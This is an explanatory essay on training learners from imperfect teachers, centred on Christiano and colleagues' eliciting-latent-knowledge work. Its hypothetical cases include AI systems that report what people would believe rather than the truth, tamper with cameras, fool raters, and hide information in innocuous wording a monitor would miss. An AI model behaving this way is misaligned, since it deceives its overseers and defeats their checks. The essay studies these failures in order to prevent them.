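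They can still be informative because EARS assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a teacher prefers 100 critical cases and 30 days of lockdown to 300 cases and 10 days. If each case costs c and each day of lockdown costs d, then

100c + 30d < 300c + 10d, so d < 10c.

The teacher has revealed that they consider a day of lockdown less bad than ten critical cases, whether or not either outcome is possible. This inference fails if the teacher would weigh cases and days differently in a realistic situation.

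EARS tracks all the weights that are consistent with the answers so far. When it treats the answers as free of noise, it presents the pair on which those weights disagree most. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let the two trajectories differ in at most two features, which they think makes the choice easier to judge. On pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway driving, EARS produced reward functions closer to the true ones than a language model did when asked to write a reward function directly. However, the answers came from the true reward function or from a language model that had read a description of the task's objectives, not from people.

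In *PRIMT* (2025), large pretrained models generate and edit trajectories. The system takes a preferred trajectory and changes as few steps as possible until the preference reverses, then assumes that the changed steps explain the difference. The reward model can then learn precisely which steps matter, provided that the judge correctly compares two such similar trajectories.

### A blur between a 5 and a 7

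Learning theorists studied questions about invented cases decades before these systems existed. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines a *membership query*, in which a learner picks any possible case and asks whether it belongs to the set it is trying to learn. In the paper's example, a learner working out the rules of poker can make up two hands, one with a pair of twos and one with a pair of jacks, and ask whether the first beats the second.

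A learner can save a lot of work by choosing which cases to ask about. Suppose a bridge can bear some whole number of tonnes between 0 and 1,023, and the learner wants to know the limit. It can ask about 512 tonnes, then about 256 or 768 depending on the answer, and find the limit in ten questions by halving the range each time. Cohn, Atlas and colleagues, in *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, describe the general strategy as asking only about the *region of uncertainty*, the cases that the learner might still classify wrongly. However, Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that queries the learner invents do not reduce the number of examples needed under one standard definition of learning, in which the learner must probably be approximately right about cases from an unknown source.

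Baum's *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) proposed a neural network learning algorithm that relies on questions about imagined situations, and suggested that a human expert could answer them for most problems of interest. Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries* reports tests in which the method learned randomly generated networks with 200 hidden units. A computer can answer any question about such a network exactly by running it.

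Lang and Baum then tried the algorithm on handwritten digits, with people answering its questions, and reported in 1992 that it had failed. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) explain in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that it failed because the algorithm typically showed people a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and their answers were very inconsistent. Angluin and colleagues add that psychologists have found such inconsistency to be normal when people try to say exactly where a concept ends.

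ReQueST's simulated teachers did not have this problem. In an experiment on the same kind of task, the questions that maximised disagreement were also ambiguous digits, but the teacher was a program that compared each image with labelled digits and always gave an answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how ReQueST would have done with people.

### Teachers who don't know or are wrong

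Angluin and colleagues responded by analysing two kinds of imperfect teacher. One sometimes answers "I don't know" but is otherwise correct, and the other sometimes gives a wrong answer without warning. For both kinds, an adversary chooses where the teacher fails, subject to a limit on the total size of the affected cases. The failures are also *persistent*, meaning the teacher gives the same answer whenever the learner repeats the question.

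A majority vote over repeated answers can't correct persistent errors, so the learner has to compare answers to related questions. If the engineer says a bridge can bear 40 tonnes but not 20, one of her answers must be wrong. But this comparison won't reveal an error that leaves her answers consistent, such as overestimating every limit by the same amount because she overlooked a crack.

The learners in the 1997 paper can tolerate undetected errors for several classes of concept, including decision trees. But they also need correct answers to *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and the teacher confirms it or supplies a case it gets wrong. Angluin had already noted that this may be too much to expect of a human expert, and that the learner could instead check its rule against random labelled cases. If the same engineer labels those cases, her labels will contain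 the same mistake about cracks.

For teachers who say "I don't know", Angluin and colleagues also study a more lenient standard of success that lets the learner's final rule classify the unanswered cases in any way. This standard makes sense for a blur between a 5 and a 7, because it doesn't matter which digit it is, but not for a pier that the engineer can't see, because the pier is either cracked or sound.

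### When the most informative question is the hardest

A question is useful if the learner's hypotheses give different answers to it and the teacher can answer it reliably. Suppose the learner is choosing between two hypotheses that disagree about a case, and the teacher judges such cases correctly with probability r. Her answer multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis it supports by r/(1 − r). This factor is 9 at r = 0.9, 1.5 at r = 0.6, and 1 at r = 0.5, where the answer provides no evidence. If her errors are independent, about 22 answers at r = 0.6 provide as much evidence as one answer at r = 0.9, measured by the average change in the logarithm of the odds.

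At the start of training, many questions that would help the learner are easy for the teacher. The learner on the square map did not know about the trap, but anyone with the map could have pointed to it. As the learner improves, the cases it is unsure about become harder for the teacher to judge too. In the search for the bridge's limit, the learner starts by asking about 512 tonnes and ends by asking whether the bridge can bear 617 tonnes or only 616. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a teacher can stop once the questions are ambiguous to both of them.

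Questions can also be hard to answer because they are strange. To separate the recorded-label hypothesis from the intended one, a question has to describe a world where the labels don't match the bridges, and the engineer has no experience of such worlds. She can still easily judge a sound bridge on an empty planet if someone describes it in those words. Cases are harder to judge when a program searches for the one on which hypotheses disagree most. In the car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues found that their search produced incomprehensible trajectories even when λ was high. They had to start each trajectory from a real state and restrict it to changes that were possible under the learned model. This made the questions easier to understand, but it also ruled out the kind of impossible jump that had revealed the trap on the map.

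A confident mistake does more harm than an inconsistent answer. Suppose the example is a bridge in an imagined world without people, with a crack in one pier below the waterline. The engineer sees a picture of the bridge from the bank and confidently labels it a success. The recorded-label hypothesis predicted a failure because nobody in that world had labelled anything, and the intended hypothesis predicted a failure because of the crack, so her answer counts against both.

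## Why a model of the teacher can fit the answers better than the truth

The *teacher-model hypothesis* says that "success" means whatever the engineer would call a success if asked. It does predict her answer about the cracked bridge in the empty world. Unlike the recorded-label hypothesis, it doesn't depend on what anyone in the imagined world has labelled, so it also predicts her answers about the sound bridge in a world without people and the heap of girders recorded as a success.

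### Why no imagined case refutes it

For a described world w, let f(w) be the true label and t(w) the label the teacher gives when asked about w. The intended hypothesis predicts f(w) and the teacher-model hypothesis predicts t(w). Her answer supports both equally if f(w) = t(w), and is evidence against the intended hypothesis if f(w) ≠ t(w). The designers therefore can't invent a world in which her answer would favour the truth over a correct model of her. To favour the truth, they would have to give feedback on the hypothesis itself instead of on cases.

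A better-informed teacher makes fewer mistakes, but the same argument applies to her. Suppose the designers send a diver to every pier before the engineer answers. The new labels rule out the hypothesis that "success" means what she would say from the bank, but not the hypothesis that it means what she would say after hearing from the diver, which also reproduces the diver's mistakes. Christiano describes this difficulty in a 2021 essay, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. In his example, a system watches video of the past few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. If the system's model of the world predicts that someone will blackmail Alice, the designers want its answers to reveal this. They could add training cases involving blackmail and label them very carefully, but the system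 might then learn to predict whatever process produced those labels.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a related result for learners that are *robustly capable*, meaning they act optimally however their environment changes. If the teacher makes mistakes during training that a learner can learn to predict, every robustly capable learner gives the teacher's answers, because an honest learner would lose reward wherever the teacher is wrong. Real learners are not robustly capable, so the theorem shows which answers training rewards most rather than which ones a given system will learn.

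Friedl and colleagues also consider a teacher who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. In their example, an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as working or faulty. A learner that predicts whether code works and a learner that predicts her label both get perfect scores. Their predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for her to find. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable learner over another, it may produce either one.

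### The cost of 200 mistakes

A learner can weigh how well a hypothesis fits the data against how simple it is. The *minimum description length* principle measures both in bits and prefers the hypothesis H with the smallest total

L(H) + L(answers | H),

where L(H) is the length of the shortest description of H, and L(answers | H) is the number of bits needed to record the answers once H is known. An answer that H predicts with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so an expected answer costs little and a surprising one costs a lot.

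Suppose the engineer answers 10,000 yes-or-no queries and gets 200 of them wrong. To allow for mistakes, the intended hypothesis needs some random noise, say a 2 percent chance that any answer is wrong. Each correct answer then costs −log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.0291 bits and each mistake costs −log₂ 0.02 ≈ 5.644 bits. The total is

9,800 × 0.0291 + 200 × 5.644 ≈ 1,414 bits,

or about 0.141 bits per answer. If her mistakes are fully predictable, the answers cost the teacher-model hypothesis nothing. It therefore wins whenever its description is less than 1,414 bits longer than that of the intended hypothesis.

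How much it saves depends on the pattern of her mistakes.

| The engineer's 200 mistakes | Cost of answers, intended hypothesis plus noise | Cost of answers, teacher-model hypothesis | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| She misses every crack below the waterline and nothing else | 1,414 bits | 0 bits | 1,414 bits |
| All are among 400 bridges in murky water, where she guesses | 1,414 bits | 400 bits | 1,014 bits |
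| She slips at random | 1,414 bits | 1,414 bits | 0 bits |

In the middle row, a model of the engineer can predict where she will guess but not what she will guess, so each of the 400 answers takes one bit to encode. In the last row, even a perfect model of her can't predict when she will slip, so any extra bits used to describe her are wasted.

More queries of the same kind increase the number of bits saved. With 100,000 answers and the same error rate, the intended hypothesis needs 14,144 bits to account for the errors, while the description of the engineer doesn't get any longer. Christiano concludes that even a small advantage for the model of the teacher will dominate if the dataset is large enough.

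### How many bits it takes to describe the engineer

At eight bits per character, 1,414 bits is about 177 characters, or roughly two lines of text. That is little room to describe a person from scratch, but the learner may already represent bridges, cracks, water and eyesight. It could then add a short rule: the engineer says a bridge is sound unless she can see a fault from the bank.

*HACHIMI-II* (2026), a paper on simulating students, gives an example of this kind of rule. To predict that a student will wrongly average two speeds, a model must include both the correct method for computing an average speed and where the student departs from it. If the learner models the engineer this way, its description of her is the truth plus a description of her mistakes. That is always longer than the truth alone, but only the description of the mistakes has to fit into 1,414 bits.

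Christiano thinks a model of the teacher could even be shorter to describe than the truth. Both hypotheses use the same model of the world, which might take a trillion bits to describe. If that model already predicts people well, the learner only needs to locate the part that predicts what people will put into the training set, which might take perhaps 1,000 bits. To answer honestly, the learner needs rules for translating the world model into ordinary language, which might take 10,000 bits. With these illustrative figures, the teacher-model hypothesis has an advantage of 9,000 bits before the engineer makes any mistakes, and 10,414 bits after the 10,000 queries.

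The advantage grows when the teacher answers in sentences. A commenter on Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a learner trained to reproduce the answer has to choose the wording the person would use. Suppose each answer has eight equally good wordings and the engineer's habits determine which she uses. Knowing the truth doesn't help predict her choice, so the intended hypothesis needs 3 more bits per answer than a model of her does. Over 10,000 answers that is 30,000 bits, even if she is always right. Christiano replied that people could instead compare pairs of answers, and the learner would be corrected only when one was unambiguously worse.

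Neural networks don't literally search for the shortest description, and results in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) suggest treating the exact number of bits with caution. Krestnikov trained language models on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. Lengthening a false rule from one stored constant to 64 did not strengthen the models' preference for correct solutions. That preference depended more on whether a model could learn to predict which false answer would appear.

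### An engineer outside the imagined world and one inside it

So far, t(w) has meant the answer of the actual engineer, who hears about w from outside. An imagined world may also contain an engineer, who knows only what she can observe from inside it. The two engineers can make different mistakes, and the learner could model either.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a formula for an idealised person who answers from observations:

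HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here q is the question, ω is what the person observes, and O(s) is what they would observe if events followed the course s. The person works out how probable each course of events is, given ω, and uses those probabilities to answer q. Even someone who reasons perfectly will give a wrong answer if the observations are misleading.

In the imagined world of the faked video example, a screen in front of the camera shows a finished bridge, but the river has no bridge. The engineer in that world watches the camera feed and reports a success. The actual engineer reads a description that mentions the screen, so she calls it a failure.

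| Imagined world | Truth | Engineer outside | Engineer inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screen shows a video of a bridge, and the description mentions the screen | Failure | Failure | Success |
| A pier is cracked, the description is a picture from the bank, and the engineer inside has sent a diver | Failure | Success | Failure |
| A pier is cracked, and neither engineer has any sign of it | Failure | Success | Success |
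| A sound bridge stands in a world without people | Success | Success | No answer |

The designers record the outside engineer's answer, so the first two rows each refute a model of the engineer inside the world, but not a model of the engineer outside it. The recorded answer in the second row is a mistake, so it also counts against the intended hypothesis. If the designers use only cases like the third row, they can't tell which engineer the learner has modelled.

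The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describe a similar pair of worlds. The camera images show a diamond on its pedestal in both worlds, but in one world the diamond is gone. A *human simulator*, a trained reporter that predicts what a person would believe, answers in both cases that the diamond is there.

How the designers pose a query determines which mistakes reach the training data. If they describe the screen and ask "Is there a bridge in this world?", they collect the outside engineer's mistakes. If they ask "What would the engineer in this world report?", the correct answer about the faked video is "success", and the learner is trained to predict someone who has been fooled. If they show the outside engineer only the camera images, she knows no more than the engineer inside and makes the same mistake. The contractors who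 judged Rahtz and colleagues' generated clips were in this position.

The question "What would you say if you were there?" is ambiguous. One engineer may answer as though she could see only the video, while another may use what she has read about the screen. Their labels would then differ even though neither misunderstands bridges.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that different ways of asking questions can interact differently with human biases. Asking people directly which of two options they prefer may be less accurate than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. For example, the designers could ask the engineer whether she accepts the bridge given that piers of this type often crack below the waterline. She might then ask for an inspection instead of answering from the picture.

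The wording of the training descriptions still matters after training, when the learner works in the actual world. There may be no written description of the situation there, so "what the engineer would answer if asked" does not specify what she would be told. A learner trained on descriptions that always mentioned screens may predict her answer as though she knew about the screen, while one trained only on camera images may predict that she would be fooled. Fuller descriptions can therefore make a learner that copies her less harmful, even if they do not stop the copying.

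### When copying her mistakes does harm

If the bridge system only sorts ordinary bridges into successes and failures, copying the engineer gives it her 2 percent error rate. This may be acceptable if she would otherwise do the same work herself and a mistake would do little harm. Some questions have no correct answer apart from what the person thinks. If the system asks which colour of paint she likes, the designers want a model of her.

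A low error rate can be misleading when the errors follow a pattern. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares simulated annotators that label medical notes in a study of treated and untreated patients. One makes random mistakes and is 85 percent accurate. Another is 93.8 percent accurate but misses 3 percent of positive cases among treated patients and 30 percent among untreated ones. If a fifth of each group is truly positive and the second annotator makes no other mistakes, it would report 19.4 percent of treated patients and 14 percent of untreated patients as positive, even though the true rates are equal. The random annotator would report 29 percent in both groups, which is too high but doesn't create a false difference between them.

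The harm is greater when a learner searches for actions that the teacher will rate highly. Suppose one design in 10,000 has a dangerous hidden fault and also looks better to the engineer than any sound design. If the learner considers 100 randomly chosen designs and builds the one she would rate highest, it has about a 1 percent chance of choosing a dangerous one. With 100,000 designs, the chance is over 99.99 percent, because the larger search is more likely to include a design that fools her, even though her error rate is the same.

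A capable learner can exploit the teacher's mistakes only if it can predict which designs will fool her. If her mistakes are random, they don't raise the predicted rating of any faulty design above that of a sound one, so they give the learner no reason to prefer a faulty design. The same predictability lets a model of the teacher fit the data better than the truth does.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this argument to extremely capable systems. People who rate outputs make regular errors that can be described compactly, so the best explanation of their answers also predicts those errors. Yudkowsky argues that a system that perfectly learned and maximised their ratings would kill them. His conclusion depends on both very strong optimisation and learning the wrong concept. A system that only labels bridges could learn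 the same wrong concept without being able to do comparable damage.

The search may also produce cases far stranger than anything in the training data. A commenter on *Stable Pointers to Value II* worried that a system might learn the category of things that make people include them among the good examples, then create "stimuli that would hack your brain if you were alive to see them". Christiano gives a more mundane case, in which an intruder enters a data centre and alters the surveillance logs. A system that has detected both reports that nobody entered, because a person who read the logs would say so.

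### The truth may be easier to learn

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that many optimistic machine learning researchers expect a sufficiently capable model to answer honestly, because this is a natural thing to learn. Designers could help by training only on questions that people answer reliably. With no mistakes in the data, the truth and a model of the teacher fit the answers equally well, and the result depends on which one the learner finds more easily.

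In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth gives an argument for expecting the learner to favour the truth over a model of the teacher. Some neural networks trained for predictive power have a single neuron, or a direction across a few neurons, that responds to trees, although nobody trained them to represent trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that summarises what matters about an object for predicting things far away from it. If a network represents "sound bridge" in the same way, the learner can use that representation without building a translation. The intended hypothesis might then take fewer bits to describe than a model of the engineer.

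Wentworth applies the argument to human values. He gives about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power will represent human values simply. A second stage of training could then use data about what people want. The data would have to be good enough to lead the learner to its representation of values, but noisy enough that the learner never finds the better-fitting model of how people produced the data. He warns that this range of data quality "may not even exist". He puts the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent if the simple representation exists, and the chance that the whole approach works in the short term at about 10 percent.

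A shorter description gives the truth a head start over a model of the engineer, but this protects the learner for only a limited number of queries unless the designers also remove the engineer's predictable mistakes. If we reverse Christiano's figures, the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe and the model of the engineer takes 10,000, so the truth starts 9,000 bits ahead. With predictable mistakes, that lead shrinks by 0.141 bits per answer. It is still 7,586 bits after 10,000 queries, but it is gone after about 64,000.

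Designers can also require the learner to represent the truth separately from what people say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that treats a statement as evidence about the world and represents whether the claim is true as an unobserved variable. Such a system could record both that the engineer called the bridge sound and that the pier is probably cracked. The designers would still have to make sure that it answers their questions from its estimate of whether the claim is true, rather than from what people said.

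Christiano proposed a way to remove the teacher model's simplicity advantage during training, but described it as very much a work in progress. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that came out of work with him, identified many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

### Mistakes the learner cannot predict

The engineer's mistakes might also be too irregular to learn. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) gives a rough indication of how regular mistakes can be, though from AI models rather than human teachers. The researchers looked for short programs that reproduced the models' wrong answers to grid puzzles, allowing a program's output to differ from the wrong answer in up to two cells. They found programs for between 43 and 54 percent of the distinct errors, depending on the model configuration.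 A learner might anticipate fewer errors than this, because finding a program after seeing an error is easier than predicting the error beforehand.

The teacher model gains an advantage only from mistakes the learner can recognise. Christiano gives the example of a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden behind something else. If the learner doesn't know about the hidden chair either, its honest answer will be the same as its prediction of the person's answer, so the wrong label doesn't push it towards modelling the person.

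Suppose the learner can detect the cracks in only 40 of the engineer's 200 cracked bridges. It classifies the other 160 as sound, as she does, so it counts only 40 of her 10,000 answers as wrong. With the noise rate set to 0.4 percent, the intended hypothesis needs 376 bits to encode her answers instead of 1,414. If the learner gets better at detecting cracks and can also predict that she will miss them, this number rises towards 1,414, even though her labels have not changed.

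## Training a model to report what it knows, not what a person would believe

A learner that can detect cracks the engineer misses has information that her labels lack. The designers could ask it about the piers, but they would first have to train it to answer questions, using her labels. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a training method that would produce honest answers anyway. Latent knowledge is information that a system uses in its calculations but doesn't show in its output.

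### The diamond in the vault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond from thieves. People can't operate the machinery themselves, so an AI system runs it. The system's main part is a *predictor*, a neural network that takes the start of a camera's video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video this model rates highest.

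Like an observation-utility agent, the system gains nothing by changing how it scores videos, but it can still choose actions that put a fake diamond on the pedestal or feed a recording to the camera. More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system. Sending someone to look could also fail, since a powerful enough system might incapacitate that person and write their report.

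To predict what the camera will show after a swap, the predictor presumably has to represent the swap in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that shares those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The simplest way to train it is on easy cases only, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The designers then hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in cases that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is happening.

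### Two reporters with the same score

To show how this could fail, they model both the predictor and the person as *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and a rule for how probable each variable's values are, given the variables it depends on. Learning the value of one variable can change the probabilities of others. The person's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

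A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It searches the points for the diamond and reports which of the person's categories the diamond's location falls into. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and reports what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | In the training data? | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
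|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Yes | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The robber tapes a crude photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | Yes | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | No | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Both reporters match every training label, so they get the same score, and more questions of the same kind won't distinguish them. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay for general readers, gives a hypothetical example of the same outcome in a language model. A questioner asks the model for an important insight. The model gives the answer he is most likely to believe, which is that the people he already dislikes are to blame for everything, and he is delighted with it.

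Christiano and colleagues use a game to study proposed remedies. A builder suggests a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the method produces a human simulator. The world can be unlikely, but the failure has to be clear. It is clear, for instance, if the predictor correctly predicts the visible effects of a theft while the reporter denies that there was one. A case where a thief replaces the diamond atom by atom over many years doesn't count, because people could disagree about whether it is still the same diamond. The builder's method also can't require much more computation than training the predictor alone, or developers would have a reason to skip it.

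### Mistakes in the labels

A single wrong label that the simulator reproduces would make it fit the labels better than the direct translator does. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the two reporters fit perfect labels equally well, and a method that favoured the direct translator could tolerate some mistakes. The number it could tolerate depends on how much data it needs. If 10,000 examples are enough, the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000, and if it needs a billion, the rate has to be below 1 in a billion.

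They suggest having people compare pairs of answers and using a second AI system to point out how a person might be wrong. If this makes the person unsure, the designers can drop the question. The designers can also look for the few examples that have an unusually large effect on the trained reporter, then relabel or discard them.

A critic that mentioned hidden cracks could help the engineer on the river bank. Searching for unusual examples would help less, because her wrong labels would be consistent with one another and no small group of them would stand out.

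### Better-informed teachers

The designers could also try to break the tie with labels from someone who knows more than the person watching the video. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results herself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, and finds nothing wrong. The operator labels the result as tampering, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong.

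But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that nobody knows. The proposal assumes that the operator's labels contain information that a simulated person couldn't work out from the video and the actions. Perfect checking would often be impossible, but this reporter only has to do as well as the direct translator, which can't report tampering that the predictor has missed.

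AI assistants could teach people new facts, such as the one about transistors, by running experiments and explaining the results. Christiano and colleagues grant that such assistants would be honest and do their job well. But the proposal also requires that people can learn everything the predictor learns with a similar amount of computation, which may be false. Training a network to predict how proteins fold could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The predictor would then contain facts that people had not learned when the available computation ran out, and the reporter could simulate the best-informed person possible within that limit.

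People could skip the explanations, have a computer search for the changes to their own Bayes net that make its predictions most accurate, and adopt those changes. This method, *imitative generalization*, helps only if the improved net still has a variable for the diamond. The best net for predicting video may not have one, and a person who used it could predict every frame without knowing how to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues compare this to getting the code of the simulation from aliens who simulate our universe. People might eventually recognise which parts of the code correspond to everyday objects, but the builder needs a procedure that does this for any net.

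### Penalties on how the reporter works

The other proposals look at how the reporter computes its answers. Training minimises

errors on the training questions + λ × penalty,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. If neither reporter makes any errors, training favours the one with the lower penalty.

| What the penalty is for | Why it should be lower for the direct translator | What has to be true |
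|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It contains a dictionary instead of a whole model of a person | The dictionary is shorter than the model of the person |
| Computation | It reuses conclusions the predictor has already reached | The training questions force the simulator into difficult reasoning that the translator can skip |
| Using late results from the predictor | It can answer before the predictor has computed the video | The predictor settles what is true before it settles what people will believe |
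| Working with many predictors | Its dictionary fits only one | Recognising that predictor takes a long description |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | Its answers all come from one model of the world | Faking consistency takes more computation than translating |

The penalty on complexity fails if the predictor is large enough, because the dictionary grows with the predictor while the model of the person doesn't. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die according to simple rules. Their predictor tracks single cells. The people see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or decay. A direct translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object. If an object consists of a million cells, its dictionary entry is enormous, while the simulator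 only needs to store how the object behaves.

The penalty on computation may also fail when the predictor is large. With 10 trillion variables in the predictor, the translator may have to use a great many of them to answer one question, whereas the simulator's work depends on the size of the person's net. Hard questions could restore the translator's advantage, but a question about an encrypted message might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever set of questions that are hard only for the simulator. They consider this approach more hopeful than any of the proposals about better labels.

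The penalty on late results works if a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that may rip later. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips. But a more careful robber rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. The fastest reporter answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

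A direct translator might locate the diamond by testing whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce gibberish with any other predictor. A simulator works with every predictor that outputs video. It can escape the penalty for doing so by storing a description of the right predictor, quickly checking for a match before it answers, and outputting nonsense if the check fails. This adds little to the simulator if the description is short, as it could be for a predictor that applies a few physical laws to a huge number of atoms.

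The penalty on inconsistency uses patterns that appear only across many answers. Suppose an innocent-looking action X has a 49 percent chance of tampering with the camera, and the vault has a separate 1 percent chance of stopping the robber. The diamond will then look safe about 50 percent of the time. People don't know what X does and put both chances at 1 percent, so whenever the diamond looks safe, they consider the two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25 percent of cases and a safe diamond in about 25 percent. It hardly ever reports both, although unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6 percent of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 percent of cases and a safe diamond in 1 percent, and the two coincide about as often as unrelated events would.

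A more elaborate simulator could search for patterns that people would find suspicious and adjust its answers to remove them. To do this, it needs information about where people's estimates are wrong. A model twice the size of the person's model might supply enough of that information while using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to run the full predictor. Christiano and colleagues say their case against consistency checks is far from conclusive.

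Designers could also require the reporter's answers to be useful to another system, but the answers could carry the useful information in a code that people don't notice. Suppose a second system has to send guards after a stolen diamond and learns about the vault only from the reporter. Training both systems for success seems to favour the truth, because a false "safe" would leave the guards at home. But the reporter could write "The diamond is safe" when it is there and "The diamond remains safe" when a robber has it. The second system would learn the difference, while people would find both answers equally reassuring. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, a language model conveyed nationality in a similar way, through the tone of its summaries.

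### Making the honest reporter cheaper

The penalty on working with many predictors resembles an algorithm from Christiano's earlier essay, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). A dictionary for a particular predictor contains a lot of information about that predictor, so the designers can count it towards the predictor's description. With the essay's figures, a dictionary that shortened this description by 9,500 bits would reduce the net number of bits needed for honest answering from 10,000 to 500, which is less than the 1,000 needed for a model of the teacher that didn't shorten the description at all.

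That essay was mainly about a learner that reuses the predictor's model of people. In the ELK report, the reporter may also build a model of people from scratch, which can still be simpler than translating, so hiding the predictor's knowledge of people from the reporter would not be enough.

Christiano and colleagues also generalise the essay's method to shorten the dictionary. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, the reporter could store a few facts about diamonds instead of storing which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. The facts might be that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the Earth's mantle, and the reporter would then search for a classifier that fits them. But the search must not be able to return a human simulator, and it is unclear whether any short set of requirements would exclude one.

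At the time, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. He was optimistic partly because several penalties dealt with the simplest human simulator, and the breaker had to invent more elaborate simulators as counterexamples.

### The contest and the search for reasons

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* opened the game to the public in early 2022. To win at least $5,000, an entrant had to propose a method that the Center could defeat only with a new counterexample. By then the Center had collected nine features that a single hypothetical world could have. One is that the system has disconnected the camera and machinery from the real vault and connected them to a convincing simulation, so nothing people do later reveals the tampering. Another is that undetectable tampering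 looks nothing like the clumsy kind, so people can't learn warning signs from failed attempts.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, which was for especially promising new ideas or proposals that took a new idea to break. A proposal could win a smaller prize for making progress in the game, even if its method could still fail in some possible world.

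Christiano and colleagues had already said they were most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator that reports a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will usually report one after 11 minutes as well. The reason may be a strong connection inside the predictor between two neurons that represent these facts. A human simulator can give the same two answers because it searches for a story that people would believe. If designers could trace the reason, they could penalise reporters whose consistency comes from such a search. Christiano and colleagues had no precise definition of a reason, but they considered the possibility that reasons concern which facts are independent of each other.

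After the contest, the Alignment Research Center released a paper on formalising the *presumption of independence*, which it called an open problem central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason to connect them. Suppose the diamond is in the room after 10 minutes in 90 percent of cases, and is there after 11 minutes in 90 percent of cases. If the two facts were unrelated, both would hold in 81 percent of cases. If both actually hold in 89 percent, the connection between the neurons would be a reason for the difference. The Center had moved from inventing penalties to the more basic mathematical question of what counts as an explanation.

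### Demanding a guarantee

A counterexample proves that a method can fail, but doesn't show how often it would fail in networks that people train. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem has a similar limit, because it covers only robustly capable learners.

Christiano and colleagues want a guarantee because they fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, before anyone has developed a replacement. Ordinary testing might not reveal the failure, since a human simulator passes every test that people can mark correctly. They add that researchers can reject many methods on paper in the time it takes to implement one. They also expect some of the reasoning in large networks to resemble inference in a Bayes net, so a method that fails on a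 Bayes net is unlikely to be reliable on a large network.

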